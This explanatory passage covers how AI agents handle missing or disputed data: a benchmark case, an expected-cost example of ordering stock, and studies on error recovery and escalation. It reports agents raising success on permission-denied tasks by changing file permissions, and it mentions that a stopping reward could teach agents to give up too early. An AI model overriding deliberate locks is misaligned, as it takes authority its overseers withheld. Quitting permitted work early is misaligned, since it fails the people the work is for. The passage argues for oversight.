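Evidence can show that data are missing, but it can't replace them. One benchmark question asked for the average surface temperature of the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the files contained no images from September. RSure-Agent noticed the gap and calculated a correct average of 314.02 K for the other three months. It then tried another method, but that also needed data it didn't have. Because the benchmark required a choice, the agent picked the option closest to its average, 314.56 K, but the right answer was 312.02 K.

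### When no trusted value remains

Outside a benchmark, the agent could have said that September was missing. The stock agent may face the same situation if the second storeroom's records are offline and nobody can count the shelves. It then has two candidate figures, 325 and 505, and can continue and state its doubt, ask a person, or stop.

The agent can reasonably continue if a wrong figure would do little harm. In a weekly summary, it can give both numbers and explain that the lower one may leave out a storeroom. It should pass this doubt on with the number, because a later step that receives only "325" will use it as if it were certain.

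If the agent has to act on the number, it can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose the shop needs a new order if it has 325 units but not if it has 505, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that 325 is right. Not ordering when it needs to would cost the shop £300 in lost sales, and an unnecessary order that it can't return would cost £900.

- Ordering has an expected cost of 0.8 × £900 = £720.
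- Not ordering has an expected cost of 0.2 × £300 = £60.

The agent shouldn't order on its own. Asking a person is worthwhile if they can settle the question in time and asking costs less than £60. If the shop could cancel the order for £20, the expected cost of ordering would be only £16, and the agent could place the order and check later. The 20% probability is a guess, so when the possible loss is large and irreversible, the agent has reason to ask even if acting comes out slightly better in the calculation.

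If an agent asked people about every mismatch, it would take a lot of their time, and many problems resolve themselves. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. The errors were the agents' own, such as typing into the wrong field, so the figures may not apply to faulty tools.

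Recovering from only some errors didn't seem to help. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some, and 21% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may account for part of the difference. The stock agent could therefore try a few harmless checks first, but should ask if it still doubts an important number.

A person should also decide when a fix would require more authority than the agent has. In RetryRealistic, Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek V4's share of correct answers on tasks with denied permissions rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, but in a real company, somebody may have locked the file on purpose.

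The agent should stop before an irreversible action, such as a payment or a deletion, if the action depends on the disputed value. Similarly, the test in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) lets an agent recover from a poor tool choice in harmless tasks, but counts the first failure in tasks with irreversible effects, because a retry can't undo them.

Current benchmarks rarely reward an agent for stopping. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) created tasks that require an agent to repeat a call, switch to an equivalent tool, or give up and escalate when no route works. The benchmarks they built on give no credit for stopping correctly, so they used the impossible tasks only for training and left them out of the final test of task success. They also avoided a separate reward for stopping, since it might teach agents to give up too early.
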